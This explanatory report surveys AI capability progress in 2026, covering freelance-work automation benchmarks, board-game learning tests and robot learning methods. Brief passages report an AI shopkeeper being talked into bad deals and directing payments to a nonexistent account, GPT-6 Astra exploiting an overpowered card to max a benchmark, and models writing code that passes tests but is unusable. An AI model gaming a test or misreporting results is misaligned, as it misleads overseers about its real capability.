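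A long job can produce more text than a model can keep in view, so the software around the model periodically replaces older material with a summary, a step called compaction. Long jobs also bring setbacks. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a 141-hour test in the video game Minecraft, in which the model got further than any AI before it. Then an explosion destroyed its best equipment, and it did little except grow potatoes for the next several hours.

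Some of these failures come from the model and others from the way people set it up. Better instructions, tools or information can fix a setup failure without any change to the model. It is hard to prove that a failure comes from the model itself, because somebody may later find a setup that fixes it. The setup can make a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9%, whereas ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard setup. Both scores are for the same model, so the software around it probably accounts for most of the difference.

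### Real freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633.

The AI agent receives the client's brief and accompanying files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and judge, by majority vote, whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. The main measure, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

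The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* added three models in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the November results:

| Results published | Model or agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Summer 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
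| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

That is an increase from about 6 projects to 99 in just over a year. With 240 projects, chance could move the top score by about six percentage points either way, far too little to explain the rise.

Many of the early failures were basic. In 2025, evaluators found that 18% of the AI agents' submissions contained corrupted files, 36% were incomplete, and 46% were of poor quality. One incomplete submission was a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. A person would have caught this by watching it, but the agents were bad at checking their own work, especially when that meant looking or listening.

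By the summer of 2026 the setup was much better. The Center for AI Safety gave each model a computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. Some of the rise since 2025 therefore comes from the better setup. But Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both had these advantages, and Fable 5 still completed almost twice as many projects. Fable 5 had a larger budget, $150 per project against $50, but mainly because it costs more to run, so most of the difference between the two looks like a difference in ability.

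The results also limit how far METR's time horizons apply. AI succeeds less often at software tasks that take people longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the freelance projects. Models failed at some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes some programming and digital art that would take a person much longer. An illustrator or a sound engineer therefore can't infer much about their own work from a forecast that AI will soon handle month-long software projects.

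Even a score of 100% wouldn't mean that AI could do all remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, as well as work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Each project's brief and files also had to contain everything needed to complete it. The index thus removes several things that make ordinary jobs hard, but keeps the difficulty of judging the result.

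### When software marks the work

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until the judge's average matched the human verdicts on four earlier models, then used it on newer ones. The judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from people, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models almost correctly.

One project shows how a judge can go wrong. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around to discover this, and AI agents are bad at that kind of computer use.

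METR found a similar problem in programming, where automatic checks are supposed to be most reliable. For *Research Update* (2025), METR staff ran the usual tests on agents' solutions to real programming tasks, then read the code to decide whether a project could adopt it without substantial extra work. According to *METR Research Update*, a LessWrong post about the study, the 18 tasks came from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote working code that the projects could not use as it stood, because it lacked adequate tests of its own, broke the project's formatting rules or was poorly written.

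The sample was small and the agents date from early 2025, so the size of the gap may be quite different now, but its cause remains. An automatic test covers only what its author thought to include, and reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever the test rewards. Scores from such tests are useful for comparing one model with the next, but they are a poor guide to how much finished work an employer would get.

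### Learning from experience

A new employee who starts out doing a job badly has usually improved by the tenth attempt. Sutskever thinks today's models can't learn this way as people do, and Epoch AI built a benchmark, EBR-bench, to test for this ability. Models repeatedly play part of *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex board game obscure enough that they are unlikely to have memorised it in training. A playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. Models can keep notes between games, and only the last games count towards the score, which is out of 21 objectives.

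The first results appeared in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), which reported that the models' scores stayed roughly flat over as many as 30 playthroughs, far below the 20 objectives an expert had achieved. The models rarely tried new strategies, and they lost 2.1 cards per round to avoidable "fatigue", compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. A guide with an experienced player's advice gained them only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so bad note-taking was not the whole problem. A more detailed guide later helped more.

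The test setup caused part of the weakness. Epoch found in August that when compaction happened earlier, GPT-5.5 scored 13 percentage points higher, or almost three objectives, while Fable 5 scored 12 points lower. An outside audit by Generality Labs concluded that the benchmark might measure learning on the job but didn't get the models' best performance. Epoch rejected most of the suggested changes because it wants to know how models perform without elaborate help.

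GPT-6 Astra then achieved a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported in October. Epoch banned the card to measure broader skill at the game, though the best human player had used the same trick. Even without the card, frontier models now do better on average than the median of the 13 people who completed Epoch's human trial, and occasionally match the best, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*.

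A model could score high just because it starts out better. To isolate learning, Epoch compares a model's result after ten playthroughs with its result when it gets only two. In July the difference was around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other frontier models gained two to three. So models have begun to learn from experience, by writing better notes. But 18 playthroughs helped so little more than ten that Epoch stopped running the longer version. People, by contrast, can need dozens of playthroughs to master this game and may improve at a job for years.

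Performance at other games has also risen quickly. Ou and Chen (2026), in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel*, report that models that could barely win a few months earlier now win over 90% of games at the easiest difficulty and up to 20% at the hardest. The models have become better at planning in a complicated game, though better training could produce this improvement without any learning during play.

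### Putting AI in charge of a business

Running a shop involves most of these difficulties. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind the Stockholm café, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through a messaging app. It lost money. It sold metal cubes below cost, let employees talk it into discounts and at one point told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

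The shop did better in a second phase later that year, and weeks with a loss became rare. By then newer models were running it, with better tools and a rule to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Because the model and the setup changed together, the trial can't separate their effects. However, the checking rule is one any employer might give a new shop assistant, and customers could still persuade the AI to make bad deals.

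In November 2026, Mollick gave Fable 5.2 the more open-ended task of launching a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment sales representatives which park and water projects local governments are planning. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties, produced the first issues, and wrote a marketing plan with prices. A year earlier, agents were delivering corrupted files. Still, research and writing are the parts of a business that suit a language model best, and getting sales representatives to pay for the newsletter is harder.

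### Is there a "growing chasm"?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take a position between those who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and those who want to protect existing institutions from it. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and AI to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how soon the effects arrive. Even if AI makes drug discovery much faster, for example, each drug must still go through years of clinical trials. They see this as a reason to reform the trials, perhaps by doing more testing in computer simulations.

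They also claim that AI's ability itself is uneven, with a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. As evidence, they cite their own evaluation, in which frontier agents did AI research and wrote papers about it that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. If the claim is right, most tests of whether AI can automate AI research are misleading, because they use tasks that software can easily check.

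The Remote Labor Index offers a way to test this, since software can't reliably mark its freelance projects. GPT-6 Astra scores only about 21% on them, compared with 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems with checkable answers. The gap is large, but comparing percentages can't settle whether it is growing. Fable 5.2 nearly doubled the best score on the freelance projects within a couple of months, while a mathematics score of 98% has almost no room to rise. Even if the gap in scores narrows, a harder mathematics test would make it look wide again.

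Kapoor and his colleagues could reply that the freelance projects aren't truly open-ended. Someone has already decided what the client needs, written it down and collected the files, and an evaluator can judge the result in about 11 minutes by comparing it with a professional's version. A researcher has to choose a question worth asking, notice when an experiment has gone wrong and decide when to give up, often with no example of a good result to copy. On this reading, AI is getting better at carrying out instructions whose results are hard to grade, and the chasm is between carrying out instructions and deciding what to do.

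The opposing argument is that "open-ended" shouldn't come to mean whatever AI still can't do. In 2025, few people would have called designing a building or animating an advertisement a verifiable task. Evaluators judge such work as a whole, partly because checklists missed ways it fell short of professional standards, and 230 of the 240 projects are private, which makes it hard for companies to train on them. AI still improved greatly. The rejected papers come from a July study that predates GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2. METR's November results also showed models getting better at designing evaluations, which is itself a kind of research.

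The second case describes 2026 better. A large gap remains between performance on checkable tasks and on research, but the freelance results are hard to reconcile with the idea that progress is mostly confined to work that software can check. Kapoor and his colleagues plan to repeat their research evaluation regularly with newer models. If papers written by the autumn's models are clearly rejected too, that would strengthen their claim considerably.

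Their argument about organisations doesn't depend on the chasm. An AI that does 41% of projects well is hard to use if nobody knows in advance which 41%. Suppose each attempt costs $150, the most that the Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend. At Fable 5's success rate, an acceptable project would cost about $950, more than the professionals' average price of $633. At Fable 5.2's rate, it would cost about $360. These figures are too high because most attempts cost less than the limit, but they leave out the time the client would spend finding the acceptable projects, with no professional's version to compare them with.

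Better models will reduce that cost, and some organisations will adapt sooner than others. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he allows that recursive self-improvement could upset his view of how AI spreads. A more ordinary possibility is that new companies will design their work around AI from the start. In graphic design or software, a new company can take customers from slower rivals without waiting for them to change. In medicine, a new company would still need a regulator's approval and doctors willing to use its product.

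## How robots learn general physical skills

Machines have usually been worse at physical work, such as cooking, cleaning, building and nursing, than at intellectual work. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match an adult at draughts or on an intelligence test, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and movement was difficult or impossible. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that our ancestors evolved to see and move well over hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless and we underestimate how difficult they are, whereas abstract reasoning is so recent that we notice how hard it is.

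A shortage of data makes the problem worse. Language models can learn from the vast amount of reasoning people have written down, but hardly anyone has recorded how their fingers move when they pull a sock out of a laundry basket. Robot makers have to collect such data themselves or find a way to need less of it. The leading approach starts with a model that can already recognize a sock because it was trained on web data, and then trains it to control a robot.

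### From camera images to movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and produces robot movements. The American company Physical Intelligence makes a well-known series of them, and Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe how a recent one works. It repeats four steps:

1. Cameras on the robot's body and wrists take pictures. The model receives these, some frames from the past few seconds, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "peel vegetables".
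2. A pretrained model with 4 billion parameters (adjustable values) turns all this into features, which are lists of numbers that represent the scene and the instruction. This part, the backbone, is Google's Gemma 3, which had already learned from images and text.
3. A smaller network with 860 million parameters, the action expert, reads the features and produces 50 movement commands at once. On most of the company's robots, such an "action chunk" covers one second.
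4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands. By then the model has looked again and produced a new chunk.

Because the network produces several commands at once, the robot can keep moving on one chunk of commands while the network computes the next. Training for π0.7 included simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds to prepare it for this lag.

The action expert learns from demonstrations, which people usually record by steering a robot by remote control. Copying the average demonstration would be a mistake. If half the operators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, the average movement goes straight into the cup. Many recent VLAs avoid this with flow matching, which starts with random noise and gradually turns it into one of the possible movements. Training minimises the following loss, given here in a slightly simplified form of the notation that Yu, Liu and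 colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, use:

L = average of ‖v(X, τ, Z, s, e) − (A − ε)‖², where X = (1 − τ)ε + τA

A is a demonstrated action chunk and ε is random noise of the same size. X is a mixture of the two in proportions set by τ, from pure noise at τ = 0 to the demonstration at τ = 1. The network v takes as input X, τ, the backbone's features (Z), the state of the robot's joints (s) and the type of robot (e). It is trained to predict A − ε, the change from the noise to the demonstration. The loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over many demonstrations, noise samples and values of τ.

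In a simplified example, an action is a single number, an operator moved the gripper 6 cm to the right, and the noise is −2. When τ is 0.25, X is 0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × 6 = 0. The network should predict 6 − (−2) = 8, so if it predicts 5, the loss is (8 − 5)² = 9. After training, the network is given new noise but not the action, and it turns the noise into an action in a few small steps. If the noise is −2 and the network predicts 8 each time, four steps of 0.25 × 8 = 2 bring the value to 6. Different noise may send the gripper around the other side of the cup, but seldom into it.

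### Learning from practice

Physical Intelligence's π0.5, from April 2025, could direct a wheeled robot to clean up in places that were not in its training data. Newer models have overtaken it, but researchers still use it as a baseline. Like most VLAs of its time, it learned by imitation. A model trained this way can at best match its demonstrations, and its small errors add up because each one leads to a situation no operator has shown it.

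*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for robots to improve by practising, as people do, through reinforcement learning. The robot attempts a task, and a person marks the attempt as a success or a failure. Sometimes an operator takes over to correct a mistake. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is done, and these predictions are used to judge individual movements. If the prediction falls from 1,000 steps to 900 after a movement of 50 steps, the movement reduced the remaining work by 100 steps, 50 more than it took.

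Movements that do well enough by this measure and all the operator's corrections get the label "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The VLA trains on all of this data, including the labels. During use, it always receives the positive label, so it can learn from its failures without repeating them.

Practice more than doubled successes per hour in two of the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. Successes per hour rise with speed as well as reliability, so the share of attempts that succeeded didn't necessarily double. An espresso counted only if the robot ground the beans, pressed the coffee, brewed it and served the cup within 200 seconds without a serious mistake. The robot also made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight. Unlike reinforcement learning in programming, the method needed a person to judge every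 attempt, limited the robot to practising in real time, and produced a separate specialist for each task.

### New combinations of old skills

π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, combines these specialists in one model. Its training data include good demonstrations, clumsy ones, outright failures, the practice attempts of earlier models, videos of people and material from the web. Training on such a mixture without further information would produce a mediocre average. Each robot recording therefore comes with notes on how long the attempt took, how good it was on a scale from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake. When the robot works, the company asks for quality 5, no mistakes and a fast pace. It can also supply a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which a separate image-generating model draws. The company considers this training recipe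 more important than the model's design, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

The single model matched the practised specialists at laundry, espresso and box assembly, and was faster at varied laundry and boxes. It did worse when Ai and colleagues removed either the notes or the recordings of earlier models at work. It came close to specialists on tasks from the "Robot Olympics", a set of hard challenges that Physical Intelligence presented in December 2025 under the heading of Moravec's paradox. The tasks include making a peanut butter sandwich and turning a shirt inside out.

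General physical work also requires doing things that no one has demonstrated. Physical Intelligence's announcement *π0.7* (2026) describes a test in which a robot was told to put a sweet potato in an air fryer. With only that instruction, it made a few false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The company then used several of these coaching sessions to train the part of the system that chooses the next step, after which the robot could do the job alone. Nobody had to steer its arms, so employers might one day teach a robot a new task through a few conversations instead of weeks of remote control.

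Folding T-shirts on an unfamiliar robot was a harder test of transfer. The company had recorded folding only on a small two-armed robot. It then had π0.7 fold shirts with two large, heavy industrial arms. These arms need a different technique, and the company had no laundry data for them. The model succeeded as often as the company's expert operators did on their first try with the same arms. The operators averaged 375 hours of remote-control experience, so the standard was fairly high, although they would presumably have improved with practice on the new arms.

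π0.7 also followed sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it. It could even go against its training. In the recordings, robots always put dishes in one bin and rubbish in another, and π0.7 was much better than earlier models at doing the reverse when told to.

The company ran these tests itself, and it is hard to say how new the tasks were. After a long search, its staff found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some related material in a public dataset. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that the training data are too broad to measure the novelty of most instructions. The folding result is the most convincing because the company knows exactly which robots it used to record folding. The air fryer result shows a weaker ability because the robot needed help to finish. Language models, by contrast, routinely combine skills in new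 ways.

### Data without robots

Collecting data by remote control is slow and expensive, and it requires a robot for every operator. The electronics company Xiaomi replaced the robots with handheld grippers fitted with sensors. People used them in homes, shops, factories, offices and outdoors while head-height cameras recorded what they saw. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports that this produced over 100,000 hours of data. Labelling it by hand would have been impractical, so an AI model described how the gripper and the objects changed in each short segment, which took about two weeks. The VLA first learned to produce the movement that leads from one state to the next. It then trained on about 10,000 more hours of data, mostly from real robots, to control their bodies and follow ordinary commands.

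The Xiaomi team also tested whether more data or a larger model helped more. It trained versions of one model on about 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of data and measured how well each predicted movements in recordings it hadn't seen. With the two smaller amounts, the errors fell and then rose again, a sign that the model was memorising its examples. With the larger amounts, they kept falling. Increasing the model's size from 2.6 to 10.5 billion parameters also helped, but less. Versions that predicted movements better also did better on real robots in unfamiliar places.

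With an average of under 10 hours of extra data per task, the finished model succeeded 75% of the time at four difficult manual tasks, compared with 40% for π0.5. On RoboCasa365, a benchmark of simulated kitchen work, it scored about 57%, ten points above the previous record.

Ordinary video is even easier to obtain, since millions of hours already exist, but it doesn't contain any commands a robot could copy. *RynnVLA-Latent* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) works around this with a common code for movement. A network compares two nearby frames of a video and summarises the change in about 600 numbers. It is trained to make these numbers capture how objects moved in three dimensions, separately from the movement of the camera, because otherwise a camera wearer turning their head would look much like someone moving a plate.

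Zhao and colleagues applied the code to 30,100 hours of video, about 40% of it showing people, 40% real robots and the rest simulations. A VLA learned to predict the code from images and instructions. It learned to translate its knowledge into a particular robot's commands only in the last step, so only that step required expensive demonstrations. The model beat the others in the comparison on six real tasks, some with human-like hands and some with a gripper on wheels. Because the training mixed several kinds of video, we can't tell from these results how much the human videos contributed. But Physical Intelligence has reported that robot models become able to learn from human video as they grow, which makes it more plausible that the web could eventually supply a good part of the missing data.

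### Do better general models make better robots?

Most VLAs have backbones with a few billion parameters, far fewer than the best general models. If robots improved whenever their backbones did, robotics would benefit from the rapid progress of general AI without waiting for more robot data. Yu and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with six backbones. Five had between 2 and 32 billion parameters, and the sixth was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model with 552 billion. They left each backbone unchanged and trained only the part that produces movements, using the same design, starting values and demonstrations each time.

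The largest backbone helped most when there were few demonstrations. This table gives success rates on LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated tabletop tasks:

| Demonstrations per task | 2 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion | 552 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.4% | 60.6% | 61.2% | 77.4% |
| 10 | 55.0% | 70.0% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| 25 | 85.2% | 83.0% | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 50 | 85.6% | 88.6% | 95.2% | 95.4% |

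Demonstrations are the scarcest ingredient, and the policy with the largest backbone did slightly better with 10 of them than the policy with the smallest backbone did with 50. With 50 demonstrations, the largest backbone's lead over the 32-billion-parameter one almost disappeared, possibly because the tasks had become too easy to reveal a difference. In simulated kitchens, where no policy came close to a perfect score, the largest backbone's lead over the best smaller one grew from about 5 percentage points with 30 demonstrations per task to about 9 with 100.

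Yu and colleagues also changed the objects and surroundings after training. Success rates fell sharply for every policy, but the policy with the largest backbone still succeeded 45.1% of the time, compared with at most 31.3% for the others. That is a clear advantage, but a robot that fails more than half the time after such changes is still far from having general physical skills.

A real two-armed robot had to pick up a phone charger, pass it from one hand to the other and plug it in. The policy with the largest backbone succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and the one with the smallest in 4 of 10. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. A third policy used the backbone of π0.5, which is also small but was trained on a lot of robot data, and succeeded in 8 of 10. When the experimenters moved the charger or the socket to unfamiliar positions,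 the scores out of 15 were 8 for the largest backbone, 7 for π0.5's and 5 for the smallest. A huge model's general knowledge therefore seems able to replace a lot of robot experience, but on this task it gave little advantage over that experience.

Size alone probably doesn't explain the results. Going from 2 to 32 billion parameters barely improved results in the kitchen tests, and in one family of models, the larger ones did worse under changed conditions. DeepSeek's model was also designed and trained differently from the rest. In the kitchen tests it received each observation as 568 tokens, compared with 212 for the others, so it may have had a more detailed view. The experiment shows that a much better general model can make a better robot, but not which of the model's qualities matters. This is compatible with Xiaomi's finding that data mattered more than size, because Xiaomi tested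 no model larger than 10.5 billion parameters.

A robot with a large backbone can still work quickly. DeepSeek's model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, and the policy reads the model's features without having it generate text. Computing an action chunk took 216 milliseconds in the kitchen tests, about twice as long as with the smallest backbone, and required four high-end chips instead of one. On the real robot, the policy that took longest to compute its actions finished the job fastest because it spent less time fumbling at the socket.

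### GPT-6 Astra at the controls

A general model can also control a robot directly, with no action module and no robot-specific training. GPT-6 Astra looks at the camera images and writes a command such as a new position for the gripper. Conventional software moves the joints, and the model looks at the result before deciding what to do next. In September 2026 the robot company Galbot, some of whose staff also worked on ScaleVLA, tried this in simulation in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). It compared Astra with π0.5 and with a combination in which π0.5 proposed movements and Astra accepted or changed them:

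| Simulated tasks | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly picking and placing, one arm | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| Harder tasks, two arms | 16% | 26% | 48% |
| Simple kitchen tasks, familiar to π0.5 | 52% | 28% | 52% |
| Longer kitchen tasks, new to π0.5 | 4% | 56% | 36% |

Astra is good at working out what to do, but π0.5 is better at the movements themselves. They did best together on the two-armed tasks, although Astra changed or replaced only 14% of the movements. On unfamiliar kitchen tasks Astra did better alone, perhaps because π0.5's proposals were often wrong. Each kitchen result comes from only 25 attempts, so the smaller gaps could be chance, but the jump from 4% to 56% could not. Astra, a general model that has never trained for a kitchen robot, was far better at new combinations of kitchen tasks than π0.5, which was built for robots.

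Astra was much worse at continuous, coordinated movement. When it had to keep a cylinder turning in a robot hand, it was on target 0.5% of the time, compared with 77% for a controller trained for the task. It also failed all five attempts to walk a humanoid through an obstacle course. The last attempt lasted 30 seconds in the simulation but took about two and three quarter hours to run, because the simulation paused for about 40 seconds while Astra made each of its 250 decisions.

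Astra does much better when it can prepare and take more steps. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) let it study each benchmark's demonstrations beforehand, write itself notes and small programs, and take ten times the usual number of steps. Astra then reached 82% on RoboDojo, the source of Galbot's harder two-armed tasks. The extra steps alone roughly tripled its success rate, because Astra often noticed that something had gone wrong and tried another way. An attempt took more than three hours on average.

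Real robots can't be given that much time, and new tasks often come without demonstrations. The same team ran Astra on eight real robots with no demonstrations and normally an hour per trial. It succeeded in 17 of 18 trials at picking up and placing rigid objects, but in none of 11 trials at inserting a plug. When one arm had to put a flower in a vase that its camera couldn't see, Astra moved the other arm to get a better view, a step that human demonstrations rarely contain, and then completed the task.

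Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) reported similar results in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, based on more than 2,000 trials in simulation and on real robots. On real robots, Astra succeeded 40% of the time without demonstrations and was reliable at basic picking and placing. Its success rate was 11% in a simulated test that required exact alignment and combined turning and sliding movements.

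Astra failed at the plug every time, while the ScaleVLA policy built on DeepSeek's model succeeded in 9 of 10 trials at a similar job with a charger. The robots and sockets differed, and the DeepSeek policy had seen demonstrations of its task, so the results don't directly compare two general models. But they suggest that a general model's knowledge is more useful for delicate work when a trained action module can draw on it several times a second than when the model has to reason through each movement. The slower reasoning is still worthwhile for planning an unfamiliar job, so a practical robot may well need both.

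Progress in general AI should therefore help robots, though probably not in step with benchmark scores. In *Where is Physical RSI capability from?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave various general models the same limited amount of practice at 18 manipulation tasks and had them learn from the results. Models with similar average scores on public benchmarks could differ widely in how well they performed at first, how fast they improved and how much they learned from failure. Li and colleagues suggest that different abilities limit different parts of this process. If they are right, a model with a higher score on an index such as the ECI may be little better at controlling a robot if it is still weak at one necessary skill, such as judging depth.

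## What holds robots back

People who build robots disagree about how soon the machines will do general physical work. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, called it "a few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American. Six months later the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, put the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity more than ten years away. Better general models help a robot plan, but it also needs the right data, a sense of touch, precise movements, very high reliability and a durable body.

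### The data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025) that robots have far too little training data. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model. Someone reading 250 words a minute nonstop would get through 13 trillion words in that time. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings and had taken just under a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much data as large models train on would take about 100,000 years.

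That is a measure of scale more than a forecast, since it assumes that data collection never speeds up, and it already has. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that the company Scale AI collected over 100,000 hours of robotics data in a year, about as much as Xiaomi recorded with handheld grippers. *PrimeSim* (2026) pools 30,110 hours of demonstrations from 22 robot platforms. Video of people has grown the most. According to *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), a project called Dyna-2 trained on a million hours of it.

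| Data | Hours | Years | 100,000 years is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg's largest robot dataset | about 8,800 | 1 | 100,000 times |
| PrimeSim's demonstrations | 30,110 | 3.4 | 29,000 times |
| Scale AI's collection | 100,000 | 11 | 8,800 times |
| Dyna-2's human video | 1,000,000 | 114 | 880 times |

An hour of video may be worth less than an hour of robot data, because it contains no robot commands. Goldberg doubts that software can recover finger movements from flat pictures accurately enough. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, tried it anyway with up to 20,854 hours of video, mostly from head-mounted cameras, and rough estimates of hand position. The model's error in predicting hand movements followed this formula:

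L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

L is the error and D is the amount of video. The paper gives D in hours, but it must be in thousands of hours, because otherwise the error would be negative at 20,000 hours. Each doubling of the data then lowers the error by about 0.002. The trend has to flatten eventually, because otherwise the error would reach zero at roughly three million hours. Real robots' average score for completing five tasks also rose, from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. So rough data can be useful in bulk, although first-person recordings are easier to learn from than the YouTube videos Goldberg had in mind.

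Simulation can supply almost any quantity of robot training data. *MolmoB0T* (2026) reports producing 88 hours of robot experience every hour on 100 graphics chips, for $2 to $5 per hour of data. At that price, 100,000 years of data would cost roughly $2 billion to $4 billion, less than Anthropic spends on computing in three months. Goldberg's objection to simulation, however, is about accuracy. Simulators work well for walking and flying, but they slightly miscalculate the small forces and deformations between fingers and objects. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

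The blog post *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* estimates how long all these sources together would take to produce 2 trillion useful tokens, the size of the training set for the language model Llama 2. One robot producing ten useful tokens a second would need over 6,000 years, which the post raises to 70,000 because much of a robot's time yields nothing new. A thousand robots would cut that to 70 years. The post then assumes ten years of simulation and ten years of human video for every robot-year, and divides by ten twice to get 0.7 years. That is too optimistic, because the three sources add up to 21 years of data per robot-year, so the 70 years should be divided by 21, not 100. The answer should be just over three years, which is still feasible for a project that the post estimates would cost about a billion dollars.

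The size of the data gap also depends on which datasets are compared. Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence, quoted in Wing's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics*, puts the gap between his company's robot data and the datasets used to train models on images and text together at a factor of only 10 to 100. The number of hours of robot data alone therefore looks like a much smaller obstacle than it did in 2025.

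Varied data is harder to collect. Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years, but all of it came from handling packages. Goldberg wants more companies to start this way, by making robots reliable at one job with conventional engineering and then using the data from that job to teach them related ones. In a UC Berkeley News interview, republished as The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he said he didn't expect robot surgeons or butlers within ten years.

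### Touch

Brooks thinks robot companies are collecting the wrong data. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already had good ways to record them and prepare them for a computer, but that they have no such tradition for touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip, and a video of someone's hands doesn't record anything they feel. In one experiment he describes, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With numb fingertips, she still succeeds but takes about four times as long, which suggests that a lack of touch makes such work slow and clumsy but not always impossible.

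EgoScale's results count against the strongest version of Brooks's claim. The model controlled jointed, human-like hands using three cameras and no touch data, and its tasks included separating one card from a deck, unscrewing bottle caps and moving liquid with a syringe. But the scores gave credit for partial success, and the robot also trained on 20 to 100 demonstrations of each task. The results still fall far short of the dexterity Brooks has in mind, which covers everything people do with their hands.

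In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a limit that fits his view better. They kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video from about 18 hours to 1,850. Errors in predicting where the robot's wrist would move fell by 10% to 20%, but errors in wrist rotation and finger position did not fall consistently. They suspect this is because human and robot hands differ too much and the estimates of hand movement are too inaccurate, so missing touch data may not be the cause. However, EgoScale, which used over ten times as much video, did get better at finger movements.

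Adding touch helps. In *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a robot using only vision succeeded 26% of the time at tasks that depend on contact. Its success rate rose to 42% with touch sensors, and to 70% when it also learned to predict what it would feel next. *T-Rex* (2026) reports that a robot that reacts to touch beat EgoScale's method by more than 30% on 12 such tasks.

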